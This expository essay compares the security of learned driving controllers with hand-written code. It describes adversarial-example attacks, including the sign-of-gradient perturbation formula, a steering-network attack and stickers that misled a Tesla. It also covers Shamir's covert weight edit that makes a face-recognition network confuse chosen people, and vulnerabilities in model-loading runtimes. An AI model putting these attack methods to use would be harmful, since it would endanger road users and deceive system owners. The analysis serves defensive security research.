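CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities. Its notes normally concern particular products, but in March 2020 it published a warning about every neural network classifier trained by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. CERT/CC described the problem as "a vulnerability in the algorithm". An attacker who can influence the network's input can force it to give a wrong answer, and can often choose which one.

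The formal version is short. Let f be the trained network, x an input and y the label that the network gives it, so that f(x) = y. The claim is that an attacker can find another input x′ such that

distance(x, x′) < ε and f(x′) = y′

where ε is a small number and y′ is a different label of the attacker's choice. For example, x could be a photo of a 50 sign, x′ the same photo with a few altered patches, and y′ the label "80". CERT/CC allows ε to be arbitrary, which claims too much if taken literally. A network's outputs change smoothly with its input, so a tiny enough change to a confidently recognised image can't flip the label. The practical claim, that the change can be too small to make a person see anything else in the image, is much better supported.

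In the cases CERT/CC knew of, finding such an input took from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers. Its examples included a 2019 closed-course demonstration in which stickers on the road made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes.

This differs from a conventional vulnerability in how well it can be repaired. Engineers can fix the overlong-message flaw in the map program by checking the length, after which no overlong message gets through that code, whatever it contains. A network retrained on photos of one stickered sign may read that sign correctly but still misread a different arrangement of stickers. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, in which developers add deliberately altered examples to the training data, but warned that this only makes attacks harder. Cleaning up the inputs beforehand, or hiding the information an attacker would use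 to calculate the alteration, stops working once the attacker knows about the defense.

The usual process for handling vulnerabilities doesn't fit either. CERT/CC notified no vendors, because the warning was about no particular product, and left the standard severity score fields blank. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring and Householder (2021), who wrote the note with two others, used a thought experiment to examine how vulnerability management would have to change if flaws in learning algorithms and in individual trained models received CVE identifiers, the public catalogue numbers given to conventional vulnerabilities.

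Adi Shamir, the cryptographer whose initial is the S in the RSA encryption system, gives a reason to expect the flaw in every network. In his lecture *The Insecurity of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), he argued that adversarial examples are a by-product of the way training separates one class of images from another. His theory also predicts how far an attacker has to alter an image. The usual measure takes the difference at each pixel, squares it, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Shamir compared three standard collections of images:

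| Image collection | Average distance between two images | Average distance to an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 9 | 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 19 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet (larger photos) | 132 | 1.11 |

He calls the adversarial distance "a kind of universal constant" of about 1. That is a loose description, since the largest of the three values is more than twice the smallest. But the distance between images grows almost fifteenfold down the table and the adversarial distance doesn't grow with it, as his theory predicts. If he is right, a sharper camera or a larger network will not solve the problem on its own.

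Shamir's second argument, about tampering, directly contradicts the CodeProject post. He agrees that people understand weights very poorly, and compares changing them to trying to raise a baby's IQ by editing its genes. Even so, he and a student worked out how to change the weights in the last layer of a face-recognition network so that it confused two chosen people. The original network was 99.35 percent accurate at telling whether two photos showed the same person. After the change, it classified about 90 percent of pairs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson photos as the same person, while its accuracy on everyone else was almost unchanged. In another version, it failed to match different photos of Leonardo DiCaprio 97 percent of the time.

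The altered network had the same design and number of weights as the original, and an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the change unless it included those people. In written code, the equivalent would be an extra instruction that mentions them in some form, which a reviewer could find. But Shamir's method relies on how face-comparison networks measure similarity, so a controller that outputs a steering angle would need a different method.

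In 2018 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, recommended that militaries avoid machine learning systems wherever an adversary can supply the input, even indirectly, until researchers better understand attacks on these systems and can defend against them. That excludes target selection and fire control. EFF encouraged militaries to invest instead in machine learning for logistics, equipment diagnostics and cyber defence.

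Cars can't follow EFF's advice without giving up learned perception, because they take their input from public roads. The rule would exclude modular cars as well as end-to-end ones, since both use neural networks to read camera images. EFF was writing about war, where a capable adversary is certain to exist and to be trying to attack. Whether drivers face a similar threat depends on what attackers want and how else they could get it.

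### Attackers take the cheapest route, through ordinary software

EFF also warned militaries that AI would run on insecure computers. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, considers this the main problem. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay first published in 2020, he compares machine learning to cryptography. Mathematicians have spent decades breaking ciphers, but attackers outside academia seldom try, because the operating system, network connection and human user of the computer running the cipher are all easier to attack than the mathematics.

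He applies this to the stop sign that researchers disguised with stickers so that a network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Someone who hacked into the system could swap the "stop" and "45 mph" labels, and the software would not detect the change. That would be easier than using stickers, and it would still work if researchers found a complete defence against them. Similarly, an attacker who wants to copy a network can reconstruct it from thousands of chosen queries, or break into the computer that stores it and take the file.

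The label swap wouldn't work on an end-to-end controller, which may have no label for "stop". But an intruder who doesn't understand the weights could still replace the weights file, alter the camera images before they reach the network, or change the steering commands after they leave it.

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on three workshops, describes "a deep stack of conventional software" beneath the visible autonomous functions. The stack is made up of operating systems, runtimes and specialised libraries, which, according to the report, are known to contain vulnerabilities.

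One of their examples weakens the case for deleting code. Machine-learning frameworks rely on large image-processing libraries, and researchers have found vulnerabilities in these libraries that an attacker could use to modify sensor data or run their own code on the system. So an image may pass through a lot of conventional code before it reaches the simple arithmetic that Karpathy praised. Topcu and colleagues also list attacks on the network itself, through poisoned training data and adversarial examples, among the unsolved problems.

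The best-known evidence for the cheapest-route view is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). The title refers to the standard white-box attack. The attacker does a calculation like the one used in training, but for each pixel instead of each weight, to find which small changes to an image will mislead the network most. Thousands of papers study attacks like this. Apruzzese and colleagues, who included researchers at Meta and two security companies, wanted to know whether criminals use them.

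They began by searching the AI Incident Database, which then had over 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then obtained data from a security company that uses neural networks to examine screenshots of web pages and catch phishing, the imitation of a bank or shop to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system had returned uncertain results for 9,174 pages aimed at the most commonly imitated sites. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

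Simple tricks could explain all 100 cases. The phishers had restyled the company's name in 25, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped the logo or other content in 20. Some pages combined several tricks, and some left the logo out. Phishers have used similar methods for decades to defeat text-recognition software, and the tricks still confused a modern detector.

This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare. The researchers looked only at pages the detector was uncertain about. An adversarial example that worked perfectly would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so they would not have examined it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can tell for certain how an attacker produced a given page. In slides for a 2023 conference talk, they rephrased their title as a question, asking whether real attackers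 compute gradients, and answered that they could not prove it "(yet)".

Their explanation for the pattern is economic. An attacker with enough resources can defeat any defence, so defences work by making attacks require more resources, and a sensible attacker picks the successful method that requires the fewest. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why his company should give priority to adversarial examples when many more common attacks already got past detection. Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by the number of queries it sends to the network, which can be misleading. A two-person team won a 2021 contest to disguise phishing pages with 320 queries, submitting its final answer after 42 days. The third-placed contestant used 608 queries but worked alone and finished on day 12.

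Apruzzese and colleagues also point out that a network is usually one component among many. Facebook checks for automated behavior, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before its content classifiers make a decision, so a spammer has to get past every layer. The researchers found 88 papers on machine-learning attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and only a fifth of these reported experiments on real systems.

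Later papers make similar arguments. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that many threats are too unlikely to justify a more robust network, or are better handled outside machine learning, though it accepts that some uses do need robust networks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection software, which watches a computer network for break-ins. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim rather than on a new search.

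Driving differs from phishing and spam in ways that weaken the argument. Facebook's outer layers can block an account before its posts reach the content classifier, but a car has to process every sign on its route. The internals of most commercial systems are secret, which makes white-box attacks difficult, but Apruzzese and colleagues note that anyone can study an open system such as openpilot. Someone who wants to crash one particular car also needs an attack to work only once, so they can put more effort into it than a phisher, whose trick has to work thousands of times.

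Schneier concedes that showing a network a misleading input is safer for the attacker than breaking into a computer, because it uses the system as its makers intended. He also concedes that it may scale better than hacking computers one at a time. He expects ordinary software to be the weakest link in the long run because he expects machine-learning security to improve, as cryptography did. If CERT/CC and Shamir are right about how deep the problem goes, that improvement may be slow.

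### Five questions on which the views part

The three views are easier to combine than they first appear, and EFF and Topcu and colleagues hold parts of two of them. Tesla could have deleted a hundred vulnerabilities and installed a network that misreads certain stickers, while every serious attacker went for the mobile connection. The disagreement is over how much each of these matters. It comes down to five questions on which the views lead to different expectations, some of them stated by their supporters and others only implied:

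| Question | Replacing code removes flaws | Networks bring new flaws | Attackers use ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does size matter? | Yes, fewer lines of code mean fewer flaws | Networks of any size have the flaw | What counts is the size and exposure of the code that remains |
| How does the system fail? | Fewer crashes, endless loops and memory errors | Wrong outputs from altered inputs, with no faulty line of code | Mostly in ways that security engineers already know |
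| Which route do attackers take? | Fewer routes, because less code handles their data | The scene in front of the sensors, or the training data and weights | Network connections, libraries and stolen access |
| Can owners detect tampering? | Attackers can't usefully alter weights that nobody understands | Altered weights can pass ordinary accuracy tests | Existing protections for files and updates matter most |
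| Can engineers prove safety and repair flaws? | They can check a few operations once and retrain to correct behavior | Retraining makes attacks harder but guarantees nothing | They can patch the surrounding software as they do now |

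## Whether size and complexity predict vulnerability in neural networks

Engineers can use methods from conventional software to roughly estimate how many flaws are in the code they delete when they adopt a neural network, and how many are in the code the network needs. The network's weights need a different measure because nobody can identify an individual weight as defective.

### Bugs in driving software

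McConnell's range of 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines covers software of every kind. Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) studied driving software in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*. They searched the public records of Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, for accepted code changes with words such as "fix" or "bug" in their titles or tags. Two researchers independently read each change and recorded the bug's cause, symptom and component. The final list contained 499 bugs from the period up to mid-2019.

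Over two years, developers fixed 243 bugs in Apollo's 344,580 lines of code, or about 0.7 per thousand lines. Over four years, they fixed 256 in Autoware's 178,762 lines, or about 1.4 per thousand. Part of the gap may come from Autoware's longer period. More than a third of the 499 bugs were errors in documentation or in the settings for building and installing the software, rather than in the driving code.

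Applied to the 300,000 lines that Tesla deleted, these densities give estimates near the bottom of McConnell's range. The last column uses the 1 to 5 percent of faults that were vulnerabilities in Windows and Red Hat Linux:

| Density from | Defects per 1,000 lines | Defects in 300,000 lines | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.7 | 212 | 2–11 |
| McConnell, low | 1 | 300 | 3–15 |
| Autoware | 1.4 | 430 | 4–21 |
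| McConnell, high | 25 | 7,500 | 75–375 |

The 1 to 5 percent figure may be too low for driving code. An attacker can't reach most of the bugs in an operating system, but anyone can change what a car's sensors detect. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a tool that searches for bugs by varying the driving scene. The tool found 17 bugs in Autoware and 13 in Behavior Agent, another driving program. An attacker who controlled only things outside the car could reliably exploit 28 of the 30. Any vehicle or pedestrian could trigger four of them by approaching from behind or the side and ending up within a metre of the front bumper.

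A search that changes the scene will mostly find bugs that the scene can trigger, so 28 out of 30 is not a fair estimate for all driving bugs. But the result does mean that planning code is more exposed than you would expect from its lack of a network connection. In Garcia and colleagues' data, 90 of the 135 planning bugs affected how the car drove. If someone at the roadside could trigger every bug of that kind, Tesla's deleted code would contain 140 to 290 vulnerabilities at the Apollo and Autoware densities, instead of 2 to 21.

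Planning had 27 percent of the 499 bugs, more than any other component. Perception had 17 percent, and control had only 4 bugs. A network that took over perception, localization, prediction, maps, planning and control would replace the components that contained 305 of the bugs. The other 194 were in parts that a learned controller would still need in some form, such as sensor calibration, device drivers, the link to the car's internal network and the supporting tools.

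The most common cause of the 499 bugs, with 139, was an algorithm that did the wrong thing, which a network can also do. Supporters of replacing code with networks point out that a network can't leak memory or get stuck in a loop, but misuse of memory and concurrency together caused only 21 of the bugs.

Later studies found a similar spread of bugs. Chen, Huai and colleagues examined 1,331 fixes made in the same two systems up to November 2023 in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). Configuration, path planning and the flow of data between components were again prominent. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), Tang and colleagues sorted 235 openpilot bugs. The largest class, at 31 percent, was in the code that connects openpilot to different car models, followed by planning and control at 26 percent. When comma.ai later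 replaced its hand-coded planner with a trained one, it removed some of the planning and control code but did not change the code that connects openpilot to cars.

Some evidence suggests that the code that engineers delete is worse than average. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) describes a study of a drone operating system with 26 components and 772 bugs, in which the autonomy components had significantly more bug fixes per thousand lines than the others. Developers also changed those components more often, and frequent change was one of the better predictors of vulnerabilities in Firefox and Linux.

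### Where the figure of 100 million lines comes from

Writers on car software often say that a modern car has 100 million lines of code. If that is right, the 300,000 lines Tesla deleted equal 0.3 percent of the code in a modern car.

The figure of 100 million lines of code in a car goes back to *This Car Runs on Code*, an early 2009 article in IEEE Spectrum. Manfred Broy, a professor of informatics in Munich, told the magazine that a new premium car "probably contains close to" that many lines, but he didn't explain how he arrived at the number.

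Broy had been more cautious two years earlier in *Engineering Automotive Software*, where he, Krüger and colleagues wrote of "tens of millions" of lines and put the compiled software in a premium car at about 100 megabytes. With 100 million lines, that would be one byte per line. A line of C usually compiles to several bytes, so although comments and blank lines take up none, ten or twenty million lines would fit the compiled size much better. Broy and colleagues expected the next generation of luxury cars to carry up to a gigabyte, or ten bytes for each of 100 million lines, but not until about 2012.

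Others have repeated the figure but left out the words "probably" and "premium". Porsche's *When software writes software* applies it to "today's car" and contrasts it with 14 million lines for a Boeing 787, although IEEE Spectrum gave 6.5 million for that aircraft. In *New Cars Will Contain 600 Million Lines of Code by 2027*, a blog post for the engineering-software company Synopsys, De Schutter and Serughetti (2025) said modern vehicles contain 300 million lines and predicted that this would double within a year.

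None of these figures is a published count, and none is for a Tesla, but the uncertainty makes little difference here. The 300,000 lines Tesla deleted would be 1.5 percent of the code in a car with 20 million lines and 0.1 percent in a car with 300 million. IEEE Spectrum also relayed a remark attributed to a Daimler manager that the radio and navigation system of a Mercedes S-Class had over 20 million lines. That system, which takes in data from outside the car, would have nearly seventy times as many lines as Tesla deleted.

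### The code that a network needs

In 2026 researchers found serious vulnerabilities in the software that loads networks, prepares their inputs and runs them.

Many developers use the PyTorch library to train networks. Its older file format could contain instructions as well as numbers, so PyTorch's developers added a loading option meant to accept only weights. In January 2026 the CVE Program's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) disclosed that a crafted file could corrupt memory even with this option on, and possibly run the attacker's code. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Version 2.10.0 fixed it, and a US government assessment from that month listed no known exploitation.

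TensorRT, an NVIDIA runtime that reads networks in a common format called ONNX, had two similar flaws. According to Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Improper Validation of Array Index* (2026), one of the operations in an ONNX file could make TensorRT write past the end of a list. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Heap-based Buffer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) reports that TensorRT also copied data from the file into a fixed space without checking its length, the same mistake as in the map program's handling of overlong messages. Either flaw could let an attacker run code.

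These cases suggest that people can attack a neural network in the way they attack a program, even though the network is a mass of numbers, because an ordinary program has to read those numbers.

To exploit the runtime flaw in a car, an attacker must first get the crafted file onto the car's computer, and someone who can do that can usually replace the network's weights. The flaw also gives the attacker control of the computer that runs the network, and perhaps of other programs on it. Developers' machines are easier targets because engineers often download networks that other people trained.

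The servers are exposed too. Triton is NVIDIA's program for running neural networks in data centres and answering requests over a network. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) gives a severity score of 9.8 to a flaw that let attackers bypass Triton's login and possibly run code or tamper with data. heise online's *AI Tools* reported five other flaws in Triton and a way to run malicious code through DALI, the NVIDIA library that prepares images and video for training. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reported that a single graphics driver update fixed 14 flaws. That update was for PCs and servers, and carmakers use different drivers.

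The tracking site stack.watch (2026) lists 34 published vulnerabilities across all NVIDIA products for 2024, 174 for 2025 and 418 for 2026 by November. This twelvefold increase is more likely to have come from people searching harder and NVIDIA releasing more products than from its code growing at the same rate. Fenton and Neil described the same problem for defect counts.

Engineers can reduce the damage from such flaws by isolating programs from one another. In February 2026, the certification body TrustCB published its security evaluation of the software that NVIDIA's in-car platform uses to divide one chip between several operating systems. Curran and colleagues write that parts of driving software often hold permissions they don't need, so a flaw in a minor component can reach an important one. This kind of separation is meant to contain that weakness.

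For Tesla, little of this code was new in version 12, since version 11 already used networks to read camera images. Replacing the planner probably reduced the total number of flaws in the car's conventional code. A company that replaces an entirely hand-written controller with its first network would have to add all of this code, and could end up with more code than before.

### Why a weight is not a defect

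A programmer can check a single line of code against its specification. If the line subtracts 10 from the speed when it rains and the specification asks for 20, the line is wrong. A programmer can't check a single weight in a neural network this way, because no specification gives its correct value.

Networks with different weights can even behave identically. The output from the earlier example has weights 2 and 5 and a constant of −0.6. Doubling all three, to 4, 10 and −1.2, doubles the output for every input. If the next layer multiplies this output by half as much as before, the network's behavior doesn't change. At least four numbers have changed, but it makes no sense to ask which version has more defects.

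Adding weights to a neural network doesn't necessarily change how it behaves. An engineer could attach a thousand new outputs to a layer of a driving network and have the next layer multiply them all by zero. The network would be larger but would drive identically. Adding code that never runs also leaves a program's behavior unchanged, but a reviewer can still find mistakes in that code.

### Robust error

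What people can measure is how often a small change to the input leads to harm. Robust error is the share of inputs for which a harmful change exists within a set distance:

R(ε) = share of inputs x for which some change δ, with size(δ) ≤ ε, makes f(x + δ) harmful

For a sign reader, "harmful" could mean reading a speed limit as higher than it is. For an end-to-end controller, it could mean steering more than five degrees from a safe angle. Suppose engineers test a sign reader on 1,000 photos. It misreads 20 of them unaltered, and an attacker can make it misread another 300 by altering them within the allowed distance ε. The ordinary error is 2 percent and the robust error is 32 percent. The two are equal when ε is zero.

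*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) uses a closely related measure called adversarial vulnerability. It counts every input whose predicted label an attacker can change, including from one wrong label to another.

Like defect density, measured robust error depends on how hard people look. A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists, but a failed one may just have been weak, so tests tend to underestimate the error. Robust error also depends on ε and on how distance is measured. For example, a sticker changes a few pixels a lot, so a limit on the change at each pixel would rule it out. Two networks are comparable only if the testers used the same inputs, the same ε and distance measure, and equally good attacks.

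At least three kinds of size might predict a network's measured vulnerability: the number of values in its input, the number of weights, and the number of examples in its training data.

### Larger images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that larger images make a network more vulnerable, and the reason is a matter of adding up small effects. Imagine a single output connected to 10,000 pixels. Engineers normally start training with random weights whose typical size is 1 divided by the square root of the number of inputs, here 0.01, to keep the output at a reasonable level. An attacker now changes every pixel by 0.001, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. All the effects push the same way, and the output moves by

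10,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.1

With a million pixels, the weights are about 0.001 each, and the same tiny change moves the output by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1. A hundred times as many pixels made the attack ten times as strong, so its strength grows with the square root of the input dimension d. Random noise moves the output by only about 0.001 in both cases, because the contributions from different pixels mostly cancel.

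Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that sensitivity to small input changes also grows with the square root of d, the number of input values, in a wide range of deep networks, however their layers are arranged. The proof covers networks before training, so they ran experiments to test whether the result holds after training. They enlarged small photos from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks with the same number of weights on each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but sensitivity grew in line with the square root of d, and vulnerability rose with it.

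This agrees with Shamir's finding that the distance to an adversarial example is roughly the same for small and large images. He measured that distance over the whole image, so if it stays at about 1 while the number of pixels, d, grows, the change at each pixel shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

Larger images don't always make networks more vulnerable. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained the networks on attacked images and made those attacks stronger, the link between image size and vulnerability weakened and eventually disappeared, at first with almost no loss of accuracy. They also tried photos that were detailed to begin with, at 256 pixels a side. Networks trained on attacked images did better on the full photos than on shrunken copies. Fitting cars with lower-resolution cameras for security would therefore probably do more harm than good.

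The attacker in these experiments could adjust every pixel, while someone on the street with a few stickers controls only a small part of the image. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) studies this case by limiting attacks to a chosen set of directions and varying the number of directions while keeping the image size fixed.

### More weights

For conventional code, more lines mean more vulnerabilities, but a neural network can be vulnerable because it has too few weights. In the best-known theoretical result about the number of weights, Bubeck and Sellke (2021, *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*) proved that a model with too few weights for its training data has to be sensitive to small changes in its input.

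Their measure of sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. If L is 32, then somewhere a small step in the input changes the output by about 32 times as much. For a model with p weights that closely fits n noisy examples, each with d input values, the law is

L ≥ about √(n × d / p)

With a million examples of 1,000 input values each, n × d is a billion. L is then at least about √1,000, or 32, for a network with a million weights, and at least about 1 for a network with a billion. A million weights are enough to fit a million examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many.

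The proof is a counting argument. Suppose each label is randomly −1 or 1, and someone picks a function with sensitivity L before seeing any data. In a space with many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is very unlikely to be near −1 and near 1 at the right places. Its chance of matching all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²), where d is the number of dimensions. Trying more functions raises the chance in proportion, and a model with p adjustable weights amounts to roughly e^p different functions. A match is therefore plausible only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

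Several assumptions go into it:

- The weights have limited size, and the output changes smoothly as they change.
- The inputs follow a distribution for which smooth functions really are nearly constant, a property called isoperimetry. Bell-shaped distributions and mixtures of them qualify.
- The labels contain noise, and the model fits them more closely than the noise allows, which means that it has memorised some of it.

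Imitation learning meets the last condition fairly well, since two drivers will steer differently through the same bend. Because of this condition, the law no longer applies if engineers stop training before the network starts to memorise noise. Bubeck and Sellke showed that training a small network to copy a large one, a common way to fit a model onto a car's chip, improves the bound only slightly.

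That formula is approximate and leaves out constants that matter. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives these constants, and one of them divides the bound by 512. The 32 in the example then becomes less than 0.1, which is too small to be a meaningful constraint. The law is much more useful for describing how sensitivity changes with size than for estimating its actual level.

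Peter also relaxed the isoperimetry assumption to allow data with more extreme values. The same bound holds up to a limit of very roughly 61 weights per example, or fewer. The billion-weight network has a thousand per example, and for such networks the guaranteed sensitivity can be lower still.

Above all, the law is a lower bound, so it rules out a small network that is both smooth and a close fit but doesn't guarantee that a large one will be smooth. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one simple type of network stayed sensitive however many weights it had, while another became robust once p reached about n × d.

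Smoothness isn't enough for good driving either. Bubeck and Sellke describe a model that meets their bound by placing a smooth bump around each training example and outputting zero everywhere else. It fits its data perfectly and has low sensitivity, but it would be useless as a controller because it would steer straight ahead in nearly every new scene.

### What measurements show about weights

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments that Madry and colleagues published in 2018, on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Small networks trained to resist attacks identified about 10 percent of attacked digits correctly. The share rose sharply to about 90 percent at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95 percent at 3 million. Other studies that Bubeck and Sellke cite also found that increasing network size improves robustness more than it does ordinary accuracy.

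Applying the law requires choosing d. The digits have 784 pixels, but most combinations of pixels don't look like a digit, so real digits vary in far fewer than 784 ways. If the effective dimension d is between 15 and 150, the law implies that a network needs between one and ten million weights, roughly the size of the best networks. Under the old rule of one weight per example, it would need only 60,000. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison "highly speculative".

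"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" also estimates how large a robust network for ImageNet must be. ImageNet has 14 million photos of about 200,000 values each. Assuming the photos' effective dimension is a hundred times smaller than 200,000, the paper estimates that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion weights. The largest network trained for robustness at the time had a billion at most, so the paper suggests that robust networks for ImageNet may not have existed because nobody had built them large enough.

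But they also mention a published estimate that puts the effective dimension of ImageNet at about 40. The law then requires about 560 million weights, and researchers had already built networks that large without solving the problem. The estimated number of weights therefore varies by a factor of fifty or more depending on the effective dimension, which nobody knows how to measure well. It is even harder to measure for driving video, because the network receives video from many cameras over time and successive frames are nearly identical. That similarity also makes it unclear what counts as one example.

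### More training data

Under the law, a network of fixed size becomes more sensitive when it has to fit twice as many noisy points. A controller trained on less data is not necessarily safer, though, because a network can be smooth around a thousand training clips and still respond wrongly on a street that isn't in them.

For scenes outside the training set, robustness seems to take more data than accuracy does. Schmidt and colleagues showed this in 2018 for the simple problem of telling apart points from two bell-shaped clouds. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) reports that a robust answer needed at least about √d times as many examples as an ordinary one, where d is the number of input values. With 10,000 input values, that is at least roughly a hundred times as many.

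A fleet that uploads millions of clips therefore has an advantage if its network is large enough to learn from them and nobody has poisoned them. It is unknown how far this carries over from clouds of points to driving footage.

### Networks of the same size

Networks of the same size can differ in vulnerability, which is some of the strongest evidence against using size as a predictor. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks with an identical design on the same small photos, varying only the training method and how strongly it penalised sensitivity. Vulnerability varied widely even though the number of weights, the input dimension and the number of original photos stayed the same.

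The gradient of the loss with respect to the input did predict vulnerability. This gradient measures how much the network's error grows when each pixel changes slightly. Its average size over many images had an almost one-to-one relationship with vulnerability across the training methods tested. It is the closest equivalent here to defect density in conventional software, and engineers can compute it with the same tools they use for training. However, a network can have small gradients at the measured points while its output changes abruptly nearby, and attackers have beaten many defences that relied on this effect.

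Continuing to train after the loss had reached its minimum also improved accuracy slightly but greatly reduced robustness. Gradients were much larger on new images than on the training images, and the gap widened as training went on. An engineer who measured a controller's sensitivity only on clips from its training set would therefore overestimate its safety on the road.

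## Whether trained controllers fail in ways that written ones do not

Attackers can use the same gradient that predicts a network's vulnerability to calculate which pixels to change and in which direction. Written control code gives them no such shortcut, although its rules can also produce a bad decision from harmless-looking input.

### How adversarial examples work

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could find very small changes to a photo that made an image classifier mislabel it. Some of these changes were too small for a person to see. Other networks often mislabeled the altered photos too, including networks with a different design or different training images. A common guess at the time was that the outputs of deep networks varied too irregularly between training examples.

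Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the opposite. In their view, networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like a plain weighted sum. If an attacker changes every input by ε, always in the direction that pushes the output the same way, the output moves by

change in output = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' argument about larger images rests on the same sum. With 10,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.01 to each input, the output moves by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.

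If the network classifies a sign as "50" whenever its output score is above zero, an attack that lowers a photo's score from 0.8 to −0.2 changes the classification. The lane-keeping rule from the first section has only two inputs, so an attacker who shifted each one slightly would add up two small effects instead of 10,000.

A real network is not a single weighted sum, but its gradient shows how it would respond to small changes if it were. Goodfellow and colleagues' method computes the gradient of the loss for each pixel, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction:

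altered image = image + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a test on images of handwritten digits that changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits readable to people. One network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

The attack worked even better on a model that tells 3s from 7s using a single weighted sum of the pixels, raising its error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent. So a model doesn't have to be deep or complicated to be vulnerable, and a handwritten program that used the same weighted sum would be vulnerable too.

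The linear explanation is incomplete. A network built from the operation max(0, W × x + b) is exactly linear only within small regions of its input space, and its slope changes at the borders between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that these borders are significantly denser in the direction of the attack than in random directions, and that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions. If the linear explanation held exactly, they would lie in the same region. The attack still works because the gradient only has to point in roughly the right direction. The linear explanation accounts well for why many small changes add up, but it can't predict exactly how a particular network will respond.

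An attacker who wants to fool a moving car also does not know the exact camera frame in advance. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed a way around this. A single, nearly invisible change can fool a network on most natural images, and the same change often works on other networks.

### From labels to steering angles

The same calculation works on a network that outputs a steering angle. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019), Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues attacked two networks they had trained on 33,608 camera images, each labeled with the steering angle at that moment, from a contest run by the online school Udacity. In one test, the networks only had to choose between left, straight and right. The smaller network, with 25 million weights, chose correctly 90 percent of the time.

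The researchers altered each of 300 images twice, once for each wrong answer. All 600 attacks on the smaller network succeeded with a change of at most 0.82, on the same distance measure that Shamir used. Each image has 49,152 values between 0 and 1, so a distance of 0.82 means a typical change of just under 0.004 per value, which is about the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary digital image can record.

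The larger network, with 467 million weights, needed a distance of up to 121, and Chernikova and colleagues suggest that its complexity made it more robust. But a distance of 121 would change a typical pixel value by more than half the range from black to white, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that the altered images look very similar to the originals. They may have scaled the pixels differently for this network, in which case the two distances aren't comparable.

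In another test, the smaller network had to predict the exact angle. The attack more than doubled the squared error for half of the 100 images and raised the squared error more than twentyfold for a tenth of them. In the researchers' illustrated example, the output changed from 4.25 to 2.25 degrees left. A car would run wide in a bend if that error lasted, but a single bad frame would have little effect before the next frame arrived.

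The researchers tested single images, so they could not tell whether a car would have left its lane. Their attacker also needs full knowledge of the network and control of a computer inside the car that can replace the camera's images. Someone with that access could probably send false steering commands directly. Calculating each altered image took about 5 seconds for the smaller network, while Tesla's software takes in 36 views a second. The study is good evidence that steering networks have the same weakness as classifiers, but much weaker evidence that anyone would attack a car this way.

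Researchers have also attacked networks whose actions change what they see next. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) covers four Atari games and three reinforcement learning methods. All the trained networks were vulnerable, though two of the methods produced more resistant ones. A change to the input designed against one network also interfered with others that had learned the same game. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) reports that adversarial changes were about ten times as effective as random noise.

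### Errors that build up

A learned controller's mistakes, unlike an image classifier's, change its next input, so one mistake can also lead to another without an attacker. If a driving controller learned from good drivers, its training clips contain few views from the wrong side of the lane line, so it is more likely to make another mistake after crossing the line.

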